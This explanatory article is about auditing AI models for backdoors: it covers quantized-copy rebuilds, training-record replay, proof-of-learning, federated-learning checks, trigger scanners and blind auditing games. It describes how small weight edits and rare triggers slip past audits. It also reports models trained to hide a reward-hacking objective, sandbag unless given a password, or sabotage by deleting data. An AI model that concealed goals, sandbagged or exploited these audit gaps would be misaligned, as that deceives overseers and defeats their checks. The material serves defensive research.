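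Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantized copy from a third party. Liu and Tsai point out that the developer's signature on the original weights doesn't help them. The third party can sign the copy, but that signature only proves where the copy came from. Someone who adds a backdoor while quantizing can sign the result just as easily.

A recipient could confirm that a quantized copy came from the original model by rebuilding it, if the publisher had recorded everything needed to do so. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. Two contained no model weights. None of the other 198 recorded the build environment, which includes details such as the compiler and the type of processor, and only 19 named the version of the quantizing program. GGUF has no field for the build environment, which partly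 explains why publishers left it out.

The environment matters because computers round numbers. Suppose a program computes 1.23 × 4.56 + 0.006 to three significant digits. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets 5.61 + 0.006, which rounds to 5.62. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 5.6148, which rounds to 5.61. Which method is used depends on the compiler, and a tiny difference can change how the quantizing program scales a whole block of weights. For one small model, four untampered rebuilds produced three different results, none of which matched the published file, so a mismatch does not prove tampering.

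Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, all by the same publisher. Using only the published description, they reproduced one. When they also supplied the right compiler setting and the precision the publisher had chosen for each part of the model, they reproduced seven on an ordinary PC processor. The recipient also needs the publisher's calibration file, which the program uses to identify the weights that matter most. Recomputing that file from the same text gave slightly different numbers, which changed 141 of the finished model's 335 tensors, the arrays that hold its weights.

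Publishers could fix most of this with one compiler setting, which made two different types of processor produce identical files in the main tests. The setting raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference small enough to be chance. An exact rebuild shows only that the copy matches the original, so it will also reproduce any backdoor the original contains.

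If the company with the coding assistant quantizes the model itself, its engineers should start from the approved full-precision files and record the program version, compiler settings and calibration file. They should also have the security team test the 4-bit result before signing it.

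## Auditing while the model is being trained

A signature on the finished coding assistant shows that nobody has changed it since its approval, but not how its weights were produced. For example, if a weight rose from 1.00 to 1.50, training may have moved it in a thousand small steps, or somebody may have added 0.50 at once. The finished file is identical in both cases, so only records from the training run can distinguish them.

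Suppose the company pays an outside provider to fine-tune the assistant, and the provider saves 100 checkpoints during training. Months later, a test finds a backdoor. The engineers can test checkpoint 50, then 25 or 75 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Seven tests are enough to show which two consecutive checkpoints the backdoor appeared between, provided it stayed in the model from then on. The engineers can then examine the data, code changes and logins from that period, and return to a checkpoint saved before the backdoor appeared. If they had only the final weights, they would have to treat the whole run as suspect.

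### What to record

An auditor who wants to repeat part of a training run needs a record of everything that affected the result. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the trainer save the weights at regular intervals and log which training examples went into each step, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The record should also include the version of the code and its libraries, the type of hardware and the name of anyone who changed something. OWASP AI Exchange recommends monitoring for suspicious changes to data, such as those made outside office hours.

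Saving the weights alone isn't enough to restart training correctly. The optimizer, the part of the program that computes the updates, usually carries information over from earlier steps. Suppose each update is 90% of the previous update plus 10% of the one computed from the new examples alone. If the previous update was 0.10 and the new examples alone give 0.02, the next update is 0.092. An auditor whose checkpoint lacks the previous update would start from zero and get 0.002. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, therefore saves the optimizer's numbers with the weights, as well as the state of the random number generator and the positions in the dataset and the learning-rate schedule.

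For a 54-gigabyte model, 100 checkpoints take up 5.4 terabytes. A common optimizer keeps two more numbers for every weight, and saving them at the same precision triples the storage needed. Fine-tuning through an adapter needs much less storage, because the base model doesn't change and the trainer has to save only the adapter's weights and their optimizer numbers.

Someone who can alter the weights may also be able to alter the log. In *ReplayAudit*, the provider hashes each step's record and links the hashes in a chain, so nobody can rewrite one record without changing the hashes that follow. The provider hands over the result before learning which steps the auditor will check. Xia and colleagues call this sealing. Sealing prevents later changes, but a provider can also seal a false record, so the auditor still has to check whether the numbers are true.

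### What loss curves can show

Engineers already watch the loss, the measure of the model's error, throughout training. A sudden rise can reveal crude sabotage, but a backdoor hardly affects the loss. If one document in 100,000 is poisoned, and the model's loss is 5.0 on that document and 3.0 on the others, the average is 3.00002 instead of 3, a difference far smaller than the normal variation between batches. The difference shrinks as the model learns the backdoor, because its loss on the poisoned documents falls. A direct edit to dormant neurons leaves the loss on ordinary text almost unchanged, even at first.

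Xia and colleagues measured how well changes in the loss and the weights point to faulty training steps. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights in six runs of 200 steps, each with five faulty steps. In three runs, the learning rate at those steps was four times too high, and in the other three, the program skipped the update. They then ranked the steps by how much the loss changed and how far the weights moved. The most unusual 15% of steps included 9 of the 15 with the wrong learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 with a skipped update. Picking 15% of steps at random would have found about two of each.

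Warning signs can also have innocent causes. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could check every step. In an early run, the gradients (the values the optimizer uses to compute updates) grew to more than 1,000 in the model's first block after about 2,000 steps, while the other blocks trained normally. The engineers replaced one component after another until they traced the problem to the way the program rounded weights to lower precision. OWASP AI Exchange advises watching for unexpected loss and for anomalies in the training data. Such signs are good reasons to investigate, but they aren't evidence of an attack.

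At each checkpoint, an auditor can also measure how far the weights have moved since the previous one, test accuracy separately for each type of task, and run the same behavioural and weight audits as on a finished model. The auditor can use earlier checkpoints as reference models for these audits, which someone who receives only the final file can't do.

### Replaying a segment

The most direct check is to repeat part of the training. A segment is the stretch between two saved checkpoints, and replaying one takes four steps:

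1. After the trainer has sealed the records, the auditor picks a segment.
2. The trainer hands over the checkpoint at its start and the training examples used in it. The auditor hashes them and compares the hashes with the sealed records.
3. The auditor loads the checkpoint and runs the recorded steps in the recorded order, with the same code and settings.
4. The auditor compares the resulting weights with the checkpoint that the trainer saved at the end.

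The checkpoint that ends one segment must also have the same hash as the one that starts the next. Otherwise somebody could edit the weights between two segments and each would still pass.

Even an honest trainer's weights may not match exactly, because rounding, which already makes quantized copies hard to rebuild, also depends on the order of additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, since each 0.4 disappears in the rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can differ between GPU models or even between two runs on the same one. The auditor therefore needs a tolerance. One measure divides the mismatch by the distance that the weights travelled during the segment:

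error = ‖*w*_replay − *w*_saved‖ ÷ ½ (‖*w*_replay − *w*_start‖ + ‖*w*_saved − *w*_start‖)

Here ‖…‖ is the norm, or length, of the difference between two sets of weights. Suppose a single weight starts at 1.00, the trainer saved 1.20 and the replay gives 1.21. The error is 0.01 / 0.205, or about 5%. If somebody had added 0.10 to the saved weight, the error would be 0.09 / 0.255, or about 35%. An auditor using a 10% tolerance would accept the unaltered segment and reject the altered one.

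### Proof-of-learning and its weaknesses

Jia and colleagues measured how far an honest replay of training can drift from the original run. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 78,000 steps and compared the replay error with the distance between two independently trained models. When they replayed one step at a time, the error was about 0.1% of that distance. When they replayed the whole run from the beginning, it was 95.5%, so the replayed model differed from the original almost as much as an independently trained one would. Using the software's deterministic mode reduced this to 56.9% but lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. Saving a checkpoint every 390 steps, once per pass through the data, kept the error well below that of a full replay, and many developers already save that often.

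To save time, their auditor replays only the largest updates in each pass, assuming that forged records contain unusually large jumps. A year later, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), most of whom had worked on the original method, found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that a dishonest trainer can exploit both the tolerance and the predictable choice of updates to get a false record accepted. They concluded that nobody can prove such a check secure without a better theory of how small hardware differences affect training.

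Proof-of-learning also addresses model theft rather than backdoors. Forging a training record should take at least as much computation as honest training, which would stop a thief from claiming a stolen model. This requirement doesn't deter a provider who does all the training and then adds a backdoor, because the provider has already done that computation.

Small edits can go undetected because they fall within the tolerance. Suppose a segment moves each of a billion weights by 0.001. The total distance is 0.001 × √1,000,000,000, or about 31.6, so a tolerance of 5% allows a mismatch of about 1.6. Someone could change one weight by 1.0, a thousand times as far as any other weight moved, and the segment would still pass. The auditor can catch this edit by also comparing the largest difference in any single weight, one of the measures Jia and colleagues tried, but any tolerance leaves some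 room for changes.

### Checking which data the trainer used

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed proof-of-training-data, which is meant to show that a model was trained on only the declared dataset, even if a dishonest trainer has a lot of time and computing power.

The first safeguard makes the training order depend on the data. The trainer hashes every example, combines the hashes with a number it chooses and uses the result as the random seed. The seed determines the initial weights and the order in which the program reads the examples. Changing one letter in one document gives a different seed and a completely different order, so the trainer can't swap in a cleaner dataset afterwards and keep the old record.

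The auditor then has to check that the saved checkpoints fit this order. A model does unusually well on text that it has just trained on, and Choi and colleagues measure this effect as

memorization = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on the example

If the average loss on other text is 3.2 and the loss on a training example is 2.9, the difference of 0.3 is the memorization. In experiments, memorization was highest on average at the first checkpoint after the model saw an example, and then faded. If the auditor tests 1% of the examples this way, the test and the check on the data order together take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. In a model with 124 million weights, the test identified checkpoints that researchers had made up without training, even though the validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training) looked normal.

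This test can't find undeclared data, because the auditor doesn't know which examples to try. To find such data, the auditor looks for segments in which the weights moved unusually far and replays them. Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one of 18 segments, either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% from a collection of computer code. In both cases the weights moved visibly further, and replaying the segment confirmed the problem.

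A backdoor can require far less data than 5% of a segment. Each segment in this experiment had about 490 million tokens, so 5% was about 25 million. If the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used had 1,000 tokens each, they would make up only 0.05% of a segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors, because it misses small additions of data and small changes to the weights.

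The method also requires the trainer to show the auditor its data, weights and code. It doesn't work for reinforcement learning because the training data comes from the model's own attempts at a task, so nobody can hash it before training starts.

### Replaying with no tolerance

The newest systems make training exactly repeatable, so a single wrong bit counts as a mismatch. Donaghy and colleagues wrote operations that add numbers in the same order on every machine, handle very small numbers identically and compute each random number from the seed and its position. Their data order doesn't depend on how many GPUs take part. An auditor can therefore repeat a step of the Open-1B training run on a different GPU, an ordinary PC processor or an Apple computer and get the same bits. Gensyn published the dataset, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps.

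Training is several times slower when it must be exactly replayable on any hardware. On six servers with eight GPUs each, the reproducible program handled 217,500 tokens a second, while an optimized version in PyTorch, the standard software, handled 1,136,000. Donaghy and colleagues describe reproducible training as about five times slower than ordinary training, but that figure leaves out the hashing of every step. With hashing, the speed fell to 169,400 tokens a second, nearly seven times slower than the PyTorch version. The researchers plan to speed up the hashing.

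Nobody can easily audit the whole run alone, either. It processed 400 billion tokens, and one of these servers would need about 110 days to repeat it without hashing. Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to check individual steps. Its claim that the model was provably trained as declared will hold only when volunteers have checked every step. To check Gensyn's training, auditors also have to rely on its own proprietary library of reproducible operations.

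Xia and colleagues chose a compromise with less overhead, in which the auditor must have the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider. They repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every bit matched. Recording the run slowed training of a 7-billion-weight model by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the texts. *Hawkeye* (2026) may reduce this slowdown. It reproduces NVIDIA GPUs' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, without changing the program that ran on the GPU. A full replay would also have to reproduce all the other operations in a training step.

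The cheaper method is good enough for the company with the coding assistant, because the company can rent the same kind of GPUs its provider uses. Exact replay on any hardware matters more for a public model whose auditors are strangers with different computers.

### What sampling catches

An auditor who replays everything pays for the training twice, so in practice auditors check a random sample. If somebody altered a fraction *f* of the segments and the auditor replays *k* of them, the chance of picking at least one altered segment is about

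1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

Each pick misses the altered segments with probability 1 − *f*, and the audit fails only if all *k* picks miss. With one altered segment in 1,000 and ten replays, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. The table gives exact figures for 1,000 segments when the auditor never picks the same one twice.

| Altered segments out of 1,000 | Chance of detection with 10 replays | Chance of detection with 100 replays | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
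|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 950 |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 258 |
| 100 | 65% | Over 99.9% | 29 |

Sampling therefore works well against a provider that cheats throughout the run, for example by skipping a tenth of the work to save money, but badly against someone who needs to interfere only once. Shorter segments don't help, because the chance of finding a single altered segment equals the share of the training that the auditor repeats, whether that share consists of ten short segments or one long one.

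The figures also assume that a replay always detects an altered segment. Suppose an attacker adds 250 undeclared documents to a run of 1,000 segments. If each goes into a different segment, a quarter of the segments are altered, and ten exact replays have a 94% chance of hitting at least one. Ten replays that allow a tolerance may all pass, because one extra document barely changes the weights. If the documents are all in one segment, ten replays have only a 1% chance of picking it. If they are part of the declared dataset, even an exact replay of the whole run will find nothing wrong, because the trainer did what the record says, so somebody still has to examine the data. Both Xia and colleagues and Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge this limit of replay.

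Choosing suspicious segments first can make sampling more efficient, but only if the signals used to choose them fit the attack. Xia and colleagues compared audits that each had a 90% chance of picking a faulty step. Concentrating on unusual steps cut the audit time by 49% and 67% in two cases with altered learning rates, but increased it by 38% when the program had skipped updates. To work out how many steps to sample, they also had to use the locations of the faults, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Some of the sample should therefore always be random.

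The auditor also has to do more work than the number of sampled segments suggests, because checking a step between two checkpoints requires first replaying the steps that lead up to it. In one demonstration, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model for 100 steps, planted three faults and drew ten steps at random to audit. The audit accepted seven steps and rejected the eighth, for which the record gave the size of the update as zero when it was about 0.085. By then the program had replayed 34 steps. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

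### Proofs that need no replay

A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check training without repeating it or seeing the data and other private inputs. The trainer computes a short piece of evidence that the calculation followed agreed rules. Verifying this evidence is fast, but producing it takes a lot of computation.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving one step of adapter training took 16.8 seconds and checking the proof took 7.6 milliseconds. For a larger adapter, proving took 31.2 seconds. At 16.8 seconds each, 10,000 steps would need about 47 hours of proving on top of the training. Proofs that cover every weight are much slower. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that needed 882 seconds per step for VGG-11, a small image classifier by current standards. At that rate, a thousand steps would take about ten days. *zkLLMPoT*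 is faster because it certifies the outcome of training rather than each step, but this gives auditors less information about what happened during training.

Proving every training step avoids the sampling problem because no step goes unchecked. At present this is practical mainly for adapters. Like replay, such a proof shows that the trainer followed the declared procedure, but the declared data could still be harmful.

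### Checking each round of federated learning

In federated learning, the server can't replay a participant's training because it doesn't have the participant's data. Robust aggregation rules limit what one round of updates can do, and audits also check the resulting model, each participant's history and the server.

In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), several participants audit the updated global model by testing it on their own data and reporting whether it looks genuine. The server combines their reports to accept or reject the update. One test measures accuracy for each class separately, because a backdoor may increase mistakes in one class while barely changing overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten characters, the method detected all the backdoor attacks tested, with a false positive rate below 5%.

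With a false positive rate just under 5%, the server could still reject up to 50 of 1,000 honest rounds. Most of those might be rounds that taught the model something unusual, such as Welsh. The perfect detection rate applies to attacks from 2020, which affected accuracy on ordinary data. Participants would have little to notice if an edit left ordinary predictions almost unchanged, as the one by Zeng and colleagues does.

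FLDetector instead follows each participant over time. It uses earlier rounds to predict what each participant will send, and flags those who differ sharply from the prediction over several rounds (*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, 2025). For example, if a participant has proposed raising one weight by 0.020, 0.019 and then 0.018, a proposal of 0.017 would fit the pattern, but −0.050 would not. The method looks for repeated differences because one odd update might come from a new batch of data.

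*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) later found that in many cases FLDetector couldn't identify the malicious participants accurately, because honest participants' data differed too much. The paper proposes FLForensics, a method that traces them after an attack instead. The server keeps checkpoints and, once someone reports an input that the model gets wrong, works out which participants contributed to the mistake. Its accuracy was at or near 100% in every experiment, and on CIFAR-10 it never flagged an honest participant. A simpler version that used only the reported input wrongly flagged more than 10% of them.

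These results come from the method's own developers, and tracing can start only after somebody has noticed the backdoor. Still, being able to trace a backdoor is a good reason for the operator to keep records from each round. Some services use secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server to protect privacy. These services can still test the combined model, but they can't trace a bad update to the participant who sent it unless they have a way to reveal that update later.

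The server may also be dishonest. It could drop some updates, invent others or publish a model that doesn't match what the participants sent. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos et al., 2026) addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs. Each participant first publishes a commitment, which fixes its update without revealing it. The server compares the direction of each update with that of the combined updates, excludes those that differ too much and averages the rest. It then proves that it performed these steps correctly. Outsiders can verify the proof without seeing any update or learning how many the server rejected.

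Under several poisoning attacks, accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points on average, if the reported "accuracy loss" means a difference in points. Producing and checking the proofs took minutes. The design is for groups of organisations rather than millions of phones, and it assumes that at most half of the participants are malicious. The server still sees every update. The proof shows that the server applied the agreed rule, so a poisoned update that points in roughly the same direction as the honest ones will pass with a valid proof.

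## Auditing a trained model by running it

Most people who use a model have no training records to replay. The company with the coding assistant may have records of its own fine-tuning, but it has only the base model's finished files. It can still do a behavioural audit by running the model on chosen inputs.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose the security team gives the assistant *N* random coding requests and finds no flaw in any answer. If the assistant's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The team wants the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time:

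(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*N*

After 3,000 clean tests, the team can be 95% confident that the assistant fails on at most one request in 1,000.

This bound applies only to requests drawn the same way as the tests, so it doesn't cover a trigger that such requests never contain. If the trigger is a six-letter code word, the team could try every possible one, but there are 26⁶, or about 309 million. At ten a second this would take almost a year, and the team would first have to know that the trigger has six letters.

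Real models can fail far more often with a trigger than without one. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained 39 language models to repeat a hostile sentence whenever a certain trigger appeared, and downloaded two more with the same backdoor. On 57 prompts without the trigger, 35 of the 41 models never produced the sentence, so by the formula their failure rate on such prompts is below about 5%. On prompts with the trigger, 34 of those 35 produced it at least 96% of the time.

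Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, some backdoors escape every practical test of a model's answers. The backdoors researchers usually plant are less well hidden, and auditors can look for their side effects.

### Calculating a trigger for an image classifier

An auditor who can't guess the trigger may be able to calculate one. The best-known method, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), searches for the smallest change that makes a classifier give every picture the same label, and repeats the search for each label. Making a normal classifier label every picture "stop sign" requires changing a large part of each picture, but a small sticker is enough if the classifier has a backdoor for that label.

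A candidate trigger consists of a pattern of colours, Δ, and a mask, *m*, which gives each pixel a number from 0 to 1. The altered version of a picture *x* is

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ

Where the mask is 0 the pixel stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. For a target label *t*, the program searches for the *m* and Δ that minimise

loss(*t*, *f*(*x*′)) + *λ* · |*m*|

Here *f*(*x*′) is the classifier's output, and |*m*| is the sum of all the numbers in the mask. The first term is small when the classifier gives the altered pictures the label *t*, and the second is small when the trigger covers little of the picture. The program adjusts *λ*, which sets the balance between the two terms, so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the pictures.

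The auditor has one trigger size per label and needs to decide whether any is suspiciously small. For example, five labels might have trigger sizes of 15, 70, 76, 80 and 86. The median is 76, and the distances from it are 61, 6, 0, 4 and 10. The auditor multiplies the median distance, 6, by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives 8.9. The smallest trigger is 61 / 8.9, or about 6.9, of these units below the median. Wang and colleagues treat any trigger more than 2 units below the median as a backdoor.

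The method was tested on six backdoored classifiers for digits, traffic signs and faces. The smallest trigger scored above 3 in all six and below 2 in their clean versions. In four of the models, the method flagged only the attacker's label. It also flagged one harmless label in a fifth model and 23 in the last, which recognises 1,283 people. That model took 5.2 hours to check, or 1.3 hours when the program dropped unpromising labels early.

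The calculated triggers worked at least as well as the real ones but did not always look like them. In one face model, the attacker's trigger had a size of 3,481, while the method found one of size 311 in a different part of the picture. An auditor can therefore prove that a shortcut exists without learning which trigger the attacker plans to use.

### Why this doesn't carry over to text

A classifier has a fixed list of labels, so the auditor can try each one, but a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can write about 10²⁷ different six-token sequences, and any of them might be the attacker's target. The outlier test is also no longer justified, because it relies on most labels being clean and roughly comparable, whereas some sentences are naturally much easier to elicit than others.

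The search is also harder in text. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter and measure whether that helps, but it can't change a token slightly. Search methods for text therefore use gradients to suggest promising replacements and then test whole tokens. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried such methods in *ToxScreen* on about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The searches never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they kept finding jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

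### Microsoft's scanner for language models

A scanner published in February 2026 by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft extracts candidate triggers from the model itself, which avoids searching the whole vocabulary. It relies on what Microsoft calls three signatures of a backdoored model: the model leaks its poisoned training data, reacts to the trigger in an unusual way internally, and responds to inexact copies of the trigger.

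The scan first tries to make the model leak its training examples. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show whose turn it is. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message, and the model writes a message to follow them. Poisoned models often reproduce an example used to plant the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. For the five model types with the hostile-sentence backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts on average.

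Next, the scanner removes duplicates and standard phrases, groups similar texts and keeps fragments that occur in at least a third of a group's texts. It joins overlapping fragments from the largest group and cuts the result into candidate triggers of 2, 5 and 10 tokens.

The scanner ranks the candidates by putting each one in front of three ordinary prompts and measuring the model's internal response. One measure uses attention, the mechanism through which each token draws on earlier ones. Attention can be shown as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each token it can draw on. The filled cells normally form one large triangle, because tokens can't draw on later ones. When the text starts with a trigger, the prompt's tokens draw on it very little, so the cells that link the two parts stay almost empty and the filled cells form two smaller triangles.

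Another measure is entropy, or how unpredictable the output is. If eight next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, it is only 0.08 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed answer pushes the entropy towards zero. The scanner also checks how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes once the candidate is there. Leaving out some corrections for empty or repetitive output, the score of a candidate is

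*L* = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*

where *A* is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, *H* is the entropy of the output, and *D* is the scaled log-probability of the usual answer. The weights *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the importance of each. All three quantities should be low for a real trigger, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For the hostile-sentence backdoor, it asks the model 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils. A normal model gives 24 different answers. If a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor.

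The candidate trigger doesn't have to match the real one exactly. In the smallest models, with 270 million weights, a single token of the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, although other models needed more tokens. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in other attacks, words different from the original trigger also elicited the harmful response.

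### How well the scanner worked

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the hostile-sentence backdoor. In two of the five it missed, the trigger was not on the list of candidates. In the other three, fragments of the hostile sentence ranked above the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt named a certain year, and the scanner detected five of them. It flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close to being flagged because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers unusually similar.

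| Models | Number tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a fixed sentence | 41 | 36 |
| Backdoor with insecure code | 6 | 5 |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the false positive rate is low. By the same reasoning as for the random tests, the true rate could be as high as 21%.

The 88% figure also comes from a narrow range of attacks. The 41 models differed in size and training method, but all had the same trigger and the same target sentence, and for the 39 that the researchers trained themselves, half the training examples were poisoned. A model might memorize poisoned documents less strongly if an attacker hides only a few hundred of them in a huge dataset. If the attacker edits a few neurons directly, the model may have no such memory, since this method needs no poisoned examples.

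Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's aim, which is true of the leak but less true of the later steps. They used different sets of weights for the fixed sentence and the insecure code, and different final tests. The test for the fixed sentence measured how similar the answers were, while the test for the insecure code used a code analyser to look for a doubling of the flaw rate. An auditor who doesn't know the aim would have to run a final test for every kind of harm that matters, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

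In the paper's tests, the scanner detected more backdoors than two rivals, BAIT and ICLScan, in every model family. However, the figures for BAIT are unreliable, because the paper gives it a detection rate of 42.8% in a family of six models, and no whole number of models out of six produces that rate.

Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner needs the model files, so it can't check a model available only through a company's interface. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that developers insert as a fingerprint to identify their model. Nobody has tried it on models that also handle images or sound.

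### Triggers that are topics

Many of these methods assume that the trigger is a particular string, but a trigger can also be a topic, which may never be worded the same way twice. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor activates when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. To test whether the trigger would leak, the researchers had the model write 512 texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and even that wouldn't have activated it. They didn't run Microsoft's whole scanner, but with so few relevant texts, its later steps would have almost nothing to analyze.

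Hughes and colleagues tested whether an auditor who knows which bad behaviour to look for can find its trigger. They added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, put each token into some 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour followed. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. The search took about 3.6 million test prompts per case, and it relied on the trigger being in the list and on the auditor knowing where in the prompt to put it. If the trigger were two unknown tokens, the list would grow to 576 million candidates.

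A high rank isn't proof of a backdoor either. In one model that was supposed to label dangerous requests as unsafe, 97% of the random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place rank wasn't evidence of a backdoor. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th because so many harmless tokens scored higher. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model whose output changes this easily is itself a warning sign, and that a careful company wouldn't deploy it anyway.

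Researchers have also tried to start from the bad behaviour and find the topic that triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues used a model's internal signals to do this, which worked for toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

### Blind audits

In all the studies so far, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves or knew what they were looking for. In a blind audit, one team hides a behaviour in a model and another has to find it without being told what it is.

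Anthropic ran such an exercise in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking (earning high scores in training without doing what the developer wants). They then trained it to conceal this objective when asked about it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, four teams investigated the model, and three of them received its weights and a sample of its training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

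The research also introduced a way around the concealment, in which the auditor has the model write the next user message instead of asking it a question. A model that has learned to hide something when it answers as an assistant may still reveal it when it writes as a user. Microsoft's scanner extracts triggers in much the same way.

A success rate of three out of four is encouraging, but the exercise had only one model, and the teams had good reason to suspect that something was wrong with it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made the task harder by including harmless models in its exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Some of the five models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities unless the prompt contained a password. This is a backdoor in reverse, since the trigger restores normal behaviour. The other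 models had quirks such as overusing double negatives.

The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal signals. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one that was underperforming and wrongly flagging all three that were not. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct example of a test question restored the full ability of every underperforming model, which exposed the one they had missed. But the same training sometimes improved the other models too, and the auditors ended up classifying only two of the five correctly.

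These results come from only five models and one team of auditors, so they can't give a reliable error rate. They do show how important it is to include untampered models in the test. An auditor who expects to find something will see evidence in any oddity, and Anthropic's exercise had no way to measure this bias.

In a later Anthropic exercise, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), a human auditor and an automated one examined two benign models and three trained to sabotage the company by deleting data or breaking code. The audit can catch such saboteurs, but nobody had trained these three to hide what they were doing.

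### Auditing many models with an AI agent

Human auditors can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that experts differ in skill and that there are too few of them to produce meaningful statistics. It proposes using AI agents as auditors.

Sheshadri and colleagues used such an agent for AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another praises everything that Anthropic researchers show it but treats other people normally. All 56 were trained not to confess to their behaviour. The agent, running Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts with each set of tools to identify each model's hidden behaviour by questioning it. It ended each attempt with ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

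| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion | Has the model continue raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | Has the model write the user's message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | Changes internal signals to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

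The three best tools worked only when a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the success rate stayed at about 35%, partly because the agent often didn't use the tools.

User sampling was especially good at finding the model that flattered Anthropic researchers, the closest of these examples to a backdoor. Ordinary questions rarely revealed the flattery, since the agent had no reason to claim it worked at Anthropic. When the model wrote the user's messages, it invented users who worked there. The agent followed up on this and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model.

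The way a model learned its hidden behaviour affected the success rate as much as the tools did. The average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model, which learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It was 22.2% for the hardest type, which learned from example conversations and was trained more strongly against confessing. On that type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Because an attacker chooses the training method, the lower figure is the safer guide to how often an audit will succeed.

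Even that figure may overstate the auditor's ability, because the agent had ten guesses and knew that every model had a hidden behavior. None of AuditBench's 56 models is clean, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model.

### What each kind of access adds

The AuditBench results show that an auditor who sees only a model's outputs can do more than ask it questions. But text completion and user sampling require control over the exact text that goes into the model, including the markers, and a hosted service may limit its customers to ordinary chat.

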